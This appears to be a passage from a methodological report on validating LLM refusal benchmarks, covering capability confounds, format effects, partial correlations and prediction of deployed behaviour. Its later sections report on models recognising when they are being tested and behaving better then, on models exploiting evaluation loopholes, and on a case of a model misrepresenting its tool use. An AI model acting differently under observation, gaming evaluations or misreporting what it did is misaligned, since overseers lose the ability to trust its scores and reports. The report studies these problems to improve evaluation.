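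Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on unsafe and harmless records, avoids this problem because the useless program gets only 0.5. Using a different score can also change the apparent agreement between benchmarks. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was 0.02 with specificity but −0.29 with F1. If E and N each offer several official scores, the developer should choose one from each before calculating the correlation.

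#### Comparisons with other measures

The team next compared the safety scores with three outside measures: success at ordinary customer-service tasks, how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and safety under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The team adjusted the correlations below for scores on MMLU and GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

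| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (specificity) | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Only AgentHarm's correlation with jailbreak safety is certain enough to interpret. With about 20 models, the study was likely to detect a correlation only if it was above roughly 0.6, so the small correlations in the table don't show that the measures are unrelated. The choice of models may also have affected the outside measures. Before any adjustment, the correlation between knowledge scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 over 21 models and −0.16 over 40, but this difference could be due to chance.

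The AgentHarm result is the audit's closest parallel to the comparison between N and E, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. It is convergent evidence that the tests have something in common, but resampling the eight developers gave a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97, so they could share a little or nearly everything. All the analyses were exploratory, and the team planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

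The jailbreak test also shows how a lack of spread in scores can hide agreement. The first version used a single jailbreak, and 11 of 22 models refused every request. Its correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. After the team averaged results over three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score, and the correlation rose to 0.72.

Two models with jailbreak results had no usable AgentHarm score, so this comparison omits them. The team tried every combination of scores the two might have had, and the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both had scored 0.90 on AgentHarm, the interval from resampling developers would run from −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero. A developer comparing N with E should likewise test the possible scores of any model that fails to complete one of them, since two missing models out of 20 can change the conclusion.

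## Testing whether the agreement is about safety

N and E correlate at 0.85 in the running example, but two tests can agree this well without measuring refusal. More capable models may do better on both, just as pupils who read well tend to do better in both history and geography. The two benchmarks may also ask questions and grade answers in the same way, so that a model whose style suits the grader scores well on each. The correlation alone can't show whether either explanation is right, so the developer also has to compare both benchmarks with tests of other things and with tests that use other methods.

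### Building a general capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check the capability explanation. Their title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combined them into one number per model:

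$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j^2 = 1.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$. Principal component analysis chooses the weights $w_j$ that make $C_i$ vary as much as possible across models. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them, every weight is positive and $C_i$ is a weighted total of the scores. $C_i$, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 sets of scores. Among the models the paper lists, this general capability score ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

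Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores meaning safer behaviour. Some of the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
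| MT-Bench | Answering well over several turns | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering questions when the passage settles the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the passage doesn't settle the answer | −0.37 |
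| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, three parts | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

QuALITY is in the table because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Ren and colleagues got broadly similar results when they replaced the capability score with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the models.

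To judge what counts as a high correlation, they also looked at how closely the capability benchmarks correlated with one another, which was 0.675 on average. They reasoned that a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability is not very distinct from it. They counted anything below 0.40 as low. By their summary, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

The 0.675 yardstick is a little too low for judging whether a safety benchmark measures capability. It is the average correlation between pairs of single benchmarks, but the table gives correlations with a combined score, which contains less noise. If the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, its typical correlation with each of the 12 benchmarks is about $\sqrt{0.708}$, or 0.84. So a safety benchmark that correlates with the combined score at 0.675 is less tied to capability than the average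 capability benchmark is. QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like capability tests by the 0.84 standard, but Chatbot Arena, at 0.62, doesn't.

Negative correlations with capability also matter for the developer's question. Ren and colleagues thought that companies couldn't misuse WMDP to claim safety, since a company can't raise its WMDP score just by training a bigger model. But if N and E share only capability, their correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with capability, $r_{NC}$ and $r_{EC}$. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so two tests that each correlate with capability at −0.85 would correlate with each other at 0.72 for that reason alone.

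### Later evidence on capability

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the data from *Safetywashing* to compare nine benchmarks that were not closely tied to capability. Many barely correlated with one another, but the three jailbreak tests, which are the closest to N and E, clearly did. Capability can't be the main reason, because the tests' correlations with capability would by themselves produce a correlation of only about 0.09 to 0.13 between any two of them. But all three apply their attacks to harmful requests from HarmBench, so they may agree partly because they share material.

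Other studies have also found weak links between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to behave unsafely as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena scores. The Arena is an imperfect measure of capability, so the true correlation between capability and safety could be somewhat higher. In the July audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found a correlation between knowledge scores and jailbreak safety of 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. The difference between these two correlations could be due to chance.

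The same audit found that, after adjusting for knowledge scores, the company that made a model accounted for 57% of the remaining variation in jailbreak safety. Models with similar knowledge scores can therefore differ widely in safety, which leaves much for a refusal test to measure besides capability. The result covers only seven companies, with at least three models each.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, accuracy on a multilingual MMLU correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks and at 0.84 with a score for cultural sensitivity. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlations shrank to −0.03 and 0.23. A model was therefore hardly any safer in languages where it did unusually well on MMLU. But a comparison of N and E depends on the differences between models,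 and removing the models' averages removes those differences, so the small correlations can't show that capable models aren't safer overall.

The choice of scoring rule can make a safety benchmark correlate with capability. Wang and colleagues' correlation between MMLU and R-Judge scores rises from 0.16 to 0.71 when the scoring rule changes from specificity to balanced accuracy. This is probably because catching unsafe actions takes more knowledge or reasoning than approving harmless ones.

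Ren and colleagues found a starker case in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, but 0.20 with another, the root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, where accuracy hardly changes.

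Ren and colleagues advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability, because they found that correlation hard to predict. Refusal tests seem to correlate less with capability than tests of truthfulness or moral knowledge do, but the developer should still check N and E on its own 20 models. Range restriction will usually weaken these correlations too in a panel of leading models.

### Traits and methods

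Psychologists have met both problems before. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method of measuring it. Scores vary with both, so two tests can agree because they share a trait or because they share a method. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they cite, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children's scores depended far more on the method than on the trait being measured.

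Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. The second column below applies this idea to N, supposing that N and E both collect free answers and have an AI model grade them. The third column comes from Campbell and Fiske's invented example.

| What the two tests share | Example with N | Correlation in the 1959 example |
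|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | N and E | 0.89 |
| Trait only | N and a multiple-choice refusal test | 0.57 |
| Method only | N and an AI-graded test of general knowledge | 0.51 |
| Neither | N and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | 0.22 |

They set four requirements. The correlations in the "trait only" row should be clearly above zero, higher than those in the "neither" row and, preferably, higher than those in the "method only" row. The traits should also relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses. The gap between 0.51 and 0.22 indicates how much a shared method adds to the correlations.

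Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between two very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. If N and E differ only in their questions, their correlation of 0.85 is closer to evidence of reliability. It shows that a model's score doesn't depend much on which set of questions it gets. A lower correlation between N and a multiple-choice refusal test, say 0.55, could be better evidence that N measures refusal.

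The table also exposes the capability problem, because a test can fail by agreeing too well with tests of something else. A classic case is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each of the three correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of an ordinary mental ability test that had a similar kind of task. The data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait.

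Tests that share a method don't always correlate more strongly than tests that share a trait. *EviDial* (2026), a study of language models and depression, filled in a full matrix of nine symptoms (the traits) and five protocols (the methods). Correlations averaged 0.74 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Safety benchmarks are harder to arrange this way because their makers didn't plan them as a set and rarely measure one concept in several formats.

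### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured. The safety labels were refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of benchmarks.

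It first dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four whose scores depended on following an answer format. One of the format-dependent benchmarks, bAbI, included an instruction to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions required two. On those 52 questions, 47 of the models scored zero. If two such tests had stayed in the analysis, they might have agreed closely about which models ignore instructions.

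#### Agreement within and between concepts

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those with the same safety label agreed less consistently than those with the same capability label, which agreed fairly consistently, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A new refusal benchmark that agrees with one established refusal benchmark may therefore disagree with another.

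The team checked this with individual items, using the kind of test that Stewart and colleagues ran on HarmBench. For each pair of benchmarks, the team predicted hidden responses either from one trait shared by both or from a separate trait for each. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Using separate traits instead of one raised AUC by 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label and by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. These gains are small but consistent with the correlations.

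Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that many safety concepts may have several sides, and compare them to the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition. Those signs need not correlate for the total to be useful. Refusal could be similar if a model learns separately to refuse weapons questions and to protect personal data. Campbell and Fiske include this possibility among three explanations for failed agreement: both tests may be poor, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing.

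The capability labels had the opposite problem, because benchmarks with different labels agreed as well as those with the same label, except for summarization. "Reasoning" and "knowledge" tests, for example, ranked the models in much the same way. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, though the average difference in the size of the correlations was only 0.04.

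#### BBQ and reasoning

The evidence is stronger for BBQ, a widely used bias test. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might name the man because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

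This probably explains only part of the link. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over the ambiguous questions and those that the passage answers. In the 2024 data, scores on the answerable questions correlated with capability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous ones fell as capability rose. Much of BBQ's resemblance to a reasoning test may therefore come from questions that its makers included for comparison. The mixture still matters in practice because several recent commercial releases used BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, and a new bias test that agrees with BBQ accuracy may be another reasoning test.

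#### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal behaved as separate concepts. With both scored so that higher is better, their average correlation was −0.42, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Using separate traits also improved item-level predictions more for this pair than for any other, by 0.062.

As in *SSP-Bench*, refusal scores may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer, and N and E could agree for that reason. The developer should therefore also compare N with an over-refusal test. If N's ranking is nearly the reverse of the over-refusal ranking, N gives little evidence that a model can recognize harm.

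#### Format against concept

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a format. They sorted the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal into multiple-choice tests, tests that match free answers to a key, and tests that an AI judge grades. They then used a regression to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlated, based on whether the pair shared a format and whether it shared a concept. Shared format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for shared concept. When they distinguished only between AI-graded benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

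These coefficients probably overstate the effect of format alone. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used an AI judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so the AI-graded benchmarks were almost the same set as the refusal benchmarks. The exception was a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, whose ranking was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the AI-graded refusal tests. This is consistent with a format effect, but it comes from only one benchmark.

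The bias benchmarks give better evidence because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than gender scores from two different benchmarks, with an average gap of 0.72. Anyone who validated a new gender-bias score against a race score from the same benchmark would find high agreement but learn little about gender bias.

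The main results also held when the team analysed older and newer models separately. Among models released since October 2024, safety benchmarks fell further behind capability benchmarks in agreement, and format had a larger advantage over concept. Replacing one AI judge with another on four benchmarks made little difference. A quirk of one judge is therefore a less likely explanation, but two AI judges may still share a bias, such as one toward long, polite refusals.

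The developer can have people grade a few hundred responses from each of N and E without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. If the correlation stays near 0.85, the AI judge isn't the cause. The developer can also turn some of N's requests into multiple-choice questions and see whether the models still rank in roughly the same order.

A lower correlation between the formats wouldn't automatically count against N, because what researchers call a method often carries real content, as Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. A model might pick the safe option in a multiple-choice question and still write dangerous instructions when asked. If users will type their requests freely, the free-answer format is part of what the developer wants to measure. Marsh, Guo and colleagues also warn that the original matrix offers no formal significance tests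 and mixes real differences with measurement error, so an unreliable multiple-choice version could make the format effect look larger than it is.

### Removing capability from the correlation

Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for general ability, and they suggest that later work should. A partial correlation does this for a single pair of tests. The developer predicts each model's N score from its general capability score and keeps the part that the prediction misses. It does the same for E, then correlates the two sets of leftovers. The result depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

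$$r_{NE \cdot C} = \frac{r_{NE} - r_{NC}\,r_{EC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NC}^2)(1-r_{EC}^2)}}.$$

Suppose N and E each correlate at 0.80 with capability. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, between them. If their actual correlation is 0.85, the partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.85 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.58. If their actual correlation were only 0.64, which a team might still report as a success, the partial correlation would be zero. Different correlations with capability would give quite different results.

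| Correlation of N and of E with capability | Agreement from capability alone | Partial correlation when N and E agree at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

If N and E correlate with capability about as weakly as the jailbreak tests in *Safetywashing* do, the first row applies and the adjustment changes little.

Squaring the partial correlation of 0.58 gives 0.34. As *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains, a squared partial correlation is a share of only the variation that remains after the adjustment. Capability already accounts for 64% of the variation in E's scores, and N accounts for about a third of the remaining 36%, which brings the total to 76%. If N and E correlated at only 0.64, N would add nothing to a prediction of E based on capability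 benchmarks, which the developer has probably run anyway.

The adjusted figure is also less certain than the original. With 20 independent models, the 95% interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.18 to 0.82, so N and E may share a lot besides capability or only a little.

Errors in the capability score make the adjustment too weak. If the score's reliability is 0.9, each test's correlation with true capability would be about 0.84 instead of 0.80, and the partial correlation would fall from 0.58 to 0.48. Building the score from many benchmarks reduces this problem, but the score can still miss skills that none of them test. Wang and colleagues caution that their measure, based on MMLU and GPQA, covers knowledge but not planning or tool use.

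Another version of the analysis replaces all three sets of scores with ranks before calculating the residuals, so it doesn't assume straight-line relationships between the scores. The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety was adjusted this way, so the knowledge that MMLU and GPQA measure can't explain it.

The same formula can control for reluctance to answer. If N and E each had a correlation of −0.42 with an over-refusal score, the average that Desai and colleagues found, the partial correlation between N and E would still be 0.82. If each correlation with over-refusal were as strong as the one in *SSP-Bench* (0.84), the partial correlation would be about 0.49.

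### When competence is part of safety

The adjustment rests on the assumption that whatever N and E share with capability is not safety. This assumption is sometimes false. A model can't refuse a request for a nerve agent hidden in a chemistry exercise if it doesn't understand the chemistry. If more capable models refuse such requests more often, they are safer in that respect, but the partial correlation discards the improvement. Ren and colleagues themselves accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents.

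Researchers in other fields know this problem. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* describes regressions that include several measures of socioeconomic position at once. Each coefficient reflects only what is unique to one measure, so no coefficient reflects what the measures share, which may be the core of the concept. *The regression trap* similarly argues that if two psychological constructs overlap by definition, the variation they share belongs to both.

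How far the objection applies to N depends on what its makers mean by safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers generally measure safety as refusal, but that recent work also counts helpfulness, such as explaining why the model can't do what the user asks. Under the broader definition, safety includes some competence, so removing all of it would distort the measure. If the makers claim only that N measures a model's willingness to refuse requests it understands, the adjustment is appropriate.

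It also matters whether real use calls for the same competence. Understanding a disguised request helps a model both in the test and with real users, so a measure of safety should include that kind of competence. It should exclude competence that helps only in the test, which may be true of replying with exactly one letter.

The developer can investigate this by splitting N's items into plain requests, which even weak models understand, and disguised ones. If capability predicts refusal mainly for the disguised requests, the objection is probably right, and the unadjusted correlation is the fairer summary. If capability predicts refusal of the plain requests just as well, understanding can't be the reason. Capable models may have had more safety training, or the judge may give higher scores to their writing style.

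The developer can also keep capability nearly constant by running N and E on several versions of one model that differ mainly in their safety training. If both tests rank the versions in the same order, differences in capability are unlikely to explain the agreement. This works only if the safety training has left the model's other abilities largely intact, which the developer can check with a capability benchmark.

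A weak agent can also look safe on AgentHarm because it tries the harmful tasks and fails. Its failure does prevent harm for now, and someone deciding whether to release that model could reasonably count that in its favor. But the failure doesn't show whether the model would refuse, and a more capable successor may succeed at the same tasks. To support a claim about refusal, the developer should score refusals and failed attempts separately, because adjusting for general capability only roughly removes the effect of failed attempts.

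Another reason Ren and colleagues give for preferring benchmarks with weak links to capability is that researchers should work on safety problems that won't go away as models become more capable. That is a sensible argument about research priorities, but it doesn't show that a benchmark tied to capability measures something other than safety. A developer choosing between two models today still needs to know which one recognizes disguised requests, even if next year's models will all be better at it.

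## From agreement to predictions about deployed behaviour

Suppose the developer has ruled out capability and format as explanations, and N and E agree because both measure refusal. The developer still doesn't know how the models will respond when real users send them harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict behaviour afterwards. It cites a medical study, covering more than 300,000 interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use.

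N's makers may hope, much as Spiker and McCandless proposed, that N will predict behaviour in use if E does. How well it does so depends on how strongly N agrees with E and how well E predicts that behaviour.

### What two correlations imply about a third

Let $Y$ be the share of harmful requests from real users that each model complies with in the six months after the study. Suppose N correlates with E at $a = 0.85$, and E correlates with $Y$ at $b = 0.40$. N's own correlation with $Y$ is then

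$$r_{NY} = ab + r_{NY\cdot E}\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

Here $r_{NY\cdot E}$ is the partial correlation between $N$ and $Y$ after removing the part of each that $E$ predicts. Like any correlation, it lies between −1 and 1, so $r_{NY}$ lies between −0.14 and 0.82 (0.34 ± 0.48).

Multiplying the two correlations to get 0.34 assumes that the partial correlation between N and behaviour in use, controlling for E, is zero. N would then have no incremental validity, meaning that it adds nothing to a prediction based on E. The assumption fails if N measures something that E does not and that matters in use. For example, N might contain disguised requests like those that users send, which would push its correlation with behaviour in use above 0.34. Or N's judge might reward long, polite refusals, and the models that write them might be unusually easy to persuade in a real conversation, which would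 push the correlation below 0.34.

If the partial correlation is between −0.3 and 0.3, N's correlation with behaviour is between 0.20 and 0.48, but 0.3 is only a guess.

N is certain to correlate positively with $Y$ only if $ab$ is larger than the square root in the formula. Squaring both and cancelling $a^2b^2$ gives the condition $a^2 + b^2 > 1$. Here $a^2$ is the share of the variation in E's scores that N accounts for (72%), and $b^2$ is the share that behaviour in use accounts for (16%). These add up to 88%, so they could be entirely separate parts of the variation. If they added up to more than 100%, they would have to overlap. With $b$ at 0.40, the two benchmarks would need to correlate above 0.92 to guarantee a positive correlation between N and $Y$.

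Both inputs are also uncertain. With 20 independent models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.05 to 0.72, so the developer could not be confident that E predicts anything. The formula holds only if both correlations describe the same models, so the developer can't simply combine a correlation of 0.40 from an earlier study of last year's models with one of 0.85 from this year's. If the developer has records of behaviour for the same 20 models, it can correlate N with those records directly and doesn't need the formula.

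*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) uses a similar multiplication to describe tests of AI agents. If a test keeps 70% of the valid signal when its makers generate the tasks, 80% when they simulate the users and 75% when they judge the results, it keeps at most 42% when they do all three. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem. It would be wrong as a rule for correlations, because N's correlation with behaviour could be more than twice the product of the two links' correlations.

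### How the link can weaken after the study

Suppose E's correlation of 0.40 with behaviour is accurate for today's models. It may not stay accurate once people rely on the scores.

If customers or regulators start to look at N, developers have a reason to train their models to do well on it. As with training on E's published items, the gains may not carry over to other harmful requests, and a correlation measured before anyone trained on N can't show whether they will. Developers might not notice the change by comparing N with E again. If the two tests are similar, training can improve both scores, so the tests still agree even though they predict real behaviour less well.

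The evidence for this is limited. The experiment with Chatbot Arena data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed how easily training can raise a score, but it didn't compare the gain with behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can raise scores even if no developer intends it. They also cite a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. So training for an unrelated purpose can change how a model behaves with little change in its scores.

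#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could recognize a test. They gave a fresh copy of the model complete records of tests and of real ChatGPT conversations and asked it to tell them apart. Separate AI monitors read the reasoning the model had written while it worked. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model schemes or cheats, and another looked for reasoning about the oversight process.

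| Sign of test recognition | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about the oversight process | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The first row alone doesn't show that the scores are misleading, because a model can recognise a mathematics exam and still give the same answers. The other two rows are more worrying. The model had these thoughts during the task, and the monitors judged that those thoughts affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in realistic conversations. None of the tests was a refusal benchmark, so the figures for N and E could be different, but a dangerous request with no conversation before it probably looks like a test too.

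If a model recognises tests and behaves differently on them, N and E can agree while both give misleading results about its behaviour in use. Suppose one model complies with 8% of harmful requests, both on tests and with real users. Another complies with 12% in use but only 2% on tests, because it recognises the tests. The second model will score as safer on both N and E, although it is more dangerous in use.

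The effect can be large across a whole panel. Suppose models differ in how much better they behave on tests than in use, and these differences add four times as much variance to both benchmarks as differences in real compliance do. If the two kinds of difference are unrelated and each benchmark also has a moderate amount of noise, N and E could correlate at 0.85 with each other while each correlates at only 0.41 with compliance in use.

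Tests of agents can have a similar problem, because another AI model often plays the user. Caban cites an experiment in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Two benchmarks with the same simulated user could agree partly because of its quirks, and Caban argues that this kind of agreement reflects the distortion they share.

#### Models unlike those in the panel

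New models can also misbehave in ways that none of the 20 did. OpenAI found a behaviour in GPT-5.1 that it calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. OpenAI would have had no reason to include this behaviour in a benchmark it had validated on earlier models.

A correlation that holds across several generations of models may not hold within one, even if no new behaviour appears. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. In a three-factor statistical model, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor, as newer models tended to do better across the benchmarks.

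The same could happen with N. If developers have improved their safety training every year, newer models will fail fewer of N's items and also comply with fewer harmful requests in use. The two rates will then correlate across a panel spanning three years, even if N can't rank models released in the same month. The developer can check for this by removing the effect of release date with a partial correlation, as it did for capability. But Zhu points out that later models really are better, so the adjustment also removes some genuine progress.

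### Tests of prediction that use other tests as the outcome

Few benchmark makers have tested whether their scores predict anything outside the benchmark. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 56 medical benchmarks for language models and looked for evidence that scores correlate with clinical performance. One benchmark had a preliminary analysis with data. Another 28 discussed the link only in theory, and the others didn't address it. (The published percentages fit a total of 53, so the exact number in the last group is unclear.)

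Chen and colleagues also tested their own checklist for rating benchmarks. For each of three benchmarks, they correlated three models' scores with the same models' scores on MedSafetyBench, a test of medical safety. Benchmarks with better checklist ratings had higher correlations. With only three benchmarks and three models, this could easily be luck, and the team calls the analysis exploratory. The analysis also used another benchmark in place of clinical outcomes, presumably because outcomes are much harder to obtain.

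In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Gevers and Daelemans tested prediction on a larger scale. They ran 23 models from six families on four well-known common-sense benchmarks and on a revised version of each that drops or rewords questions. They then checked how well the scores predicted results on eight tasks that require common sense, such as working out what a character wrongly believes.

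Three of the four revised benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals did, and the revisions did not reliably improve prediction. The fourth, WinoWhat, ranked them differently and correlated less strongly with the false-belief task (0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original, WinoGrande). So even if N's items are cleaner than E's, as its makers may argue, that doesn't show that N predicts behaviour better than E does.

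Most of the reliable positive correlations involved two of the eight tasks, one on false beliefs and one on judging whether a series of physical events is plausible. On average, a benchmark's top three models and a task's top three had about one model in common, and a model's position differed by six places between the two rankings. Someone who chose a model by its benchmark score would often have missed the best one for the task.

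Gevers and Daelemans also predicted results for model families they had left out of the fitting, which closely approximates predicting results for a new kind of model. For the false-belief task, a prediction based on model size and general test scores was less accurate than predicting the average score for every model. Adding the commonsense scores let them predict 48% of the variation. For sarcasm, no version of the prediction beat the average. If the developer has an outcome to predict, it can run the same check on N by leaving out one company's models at a time.

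The outcomes in this study were themselves multiple-choice tests, some with fewer than 100 questions. None of the individual correlations was statistically significant after adjustment for model size, family and general ability, though 23 models are too few to detect a modest link.

Zhu's paper, also from August 2026, uses "predictive" in a still weaker sense. Four of its 12 benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or tool use. In a structural test, Zhu checked whether these four form a group of their own, beyond what they share with the other eight. By the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, they don't. In a predictive test, Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other 11. Three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a single average.

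The results of the two tests therefore seem to conflict on whether one general score is enough. Zhu explains that the structural test requires a second factor that clearly stands out from random data, while the predictive test requires only a small but consistent gain in accuracy. The gain also appeared for the other eight benchmarks, so it isn't evidence of a special economic ability. It reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

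All the scores came from one leaderboard on one day, 6 July 2026, so by the 1955 definition they are concurrent evidence, however the prediction is done. Zhu says this evidence leaves open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks. A team that estimates E's scores from N's and calls the result predictive validity would be using "predictive" in Zhu's sense.

### Forecasts compared with production traffic

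The forecasts by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI are much closer to what the developer needs. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders counted the same misbehaviours in real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

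Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of the variation here is between kinds of misbehaviour, so this correlation measures something different from the $b$ of the earlier formula, which compares models. If one kind of misbehaviour is always a hundred times as common as another, even a crude forecast will get a high correlation.

Two simpler forecasts provide a better comparison. One assumes each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts are the closest thing in the study to E. The table shows how often the simulated conversations gave a more accurate forecast for GPT-5.4.

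| Compared with | All categories | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Assuming no change | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour no better than assuming they would match its predecessor's. OpenAI had preregistered a prediction that the simulation would do better, and reported that the data didn't support it. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories, so assuming no change was already fairly accurate. The simulation was more useful when the rate had changed, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

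The result for the challenging prompts is the most relevant to N. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, comparing two models' scores on these prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulation predicted it correctly in 92% of the same cases. This shows that a test made entirely of real, difficult prompts can fail to predict which of two successive models will misbehave more. However, the percentages could come from as few as 13 comparisons, all between models from one company, so such tests may still be useful for comparing models from different companies.

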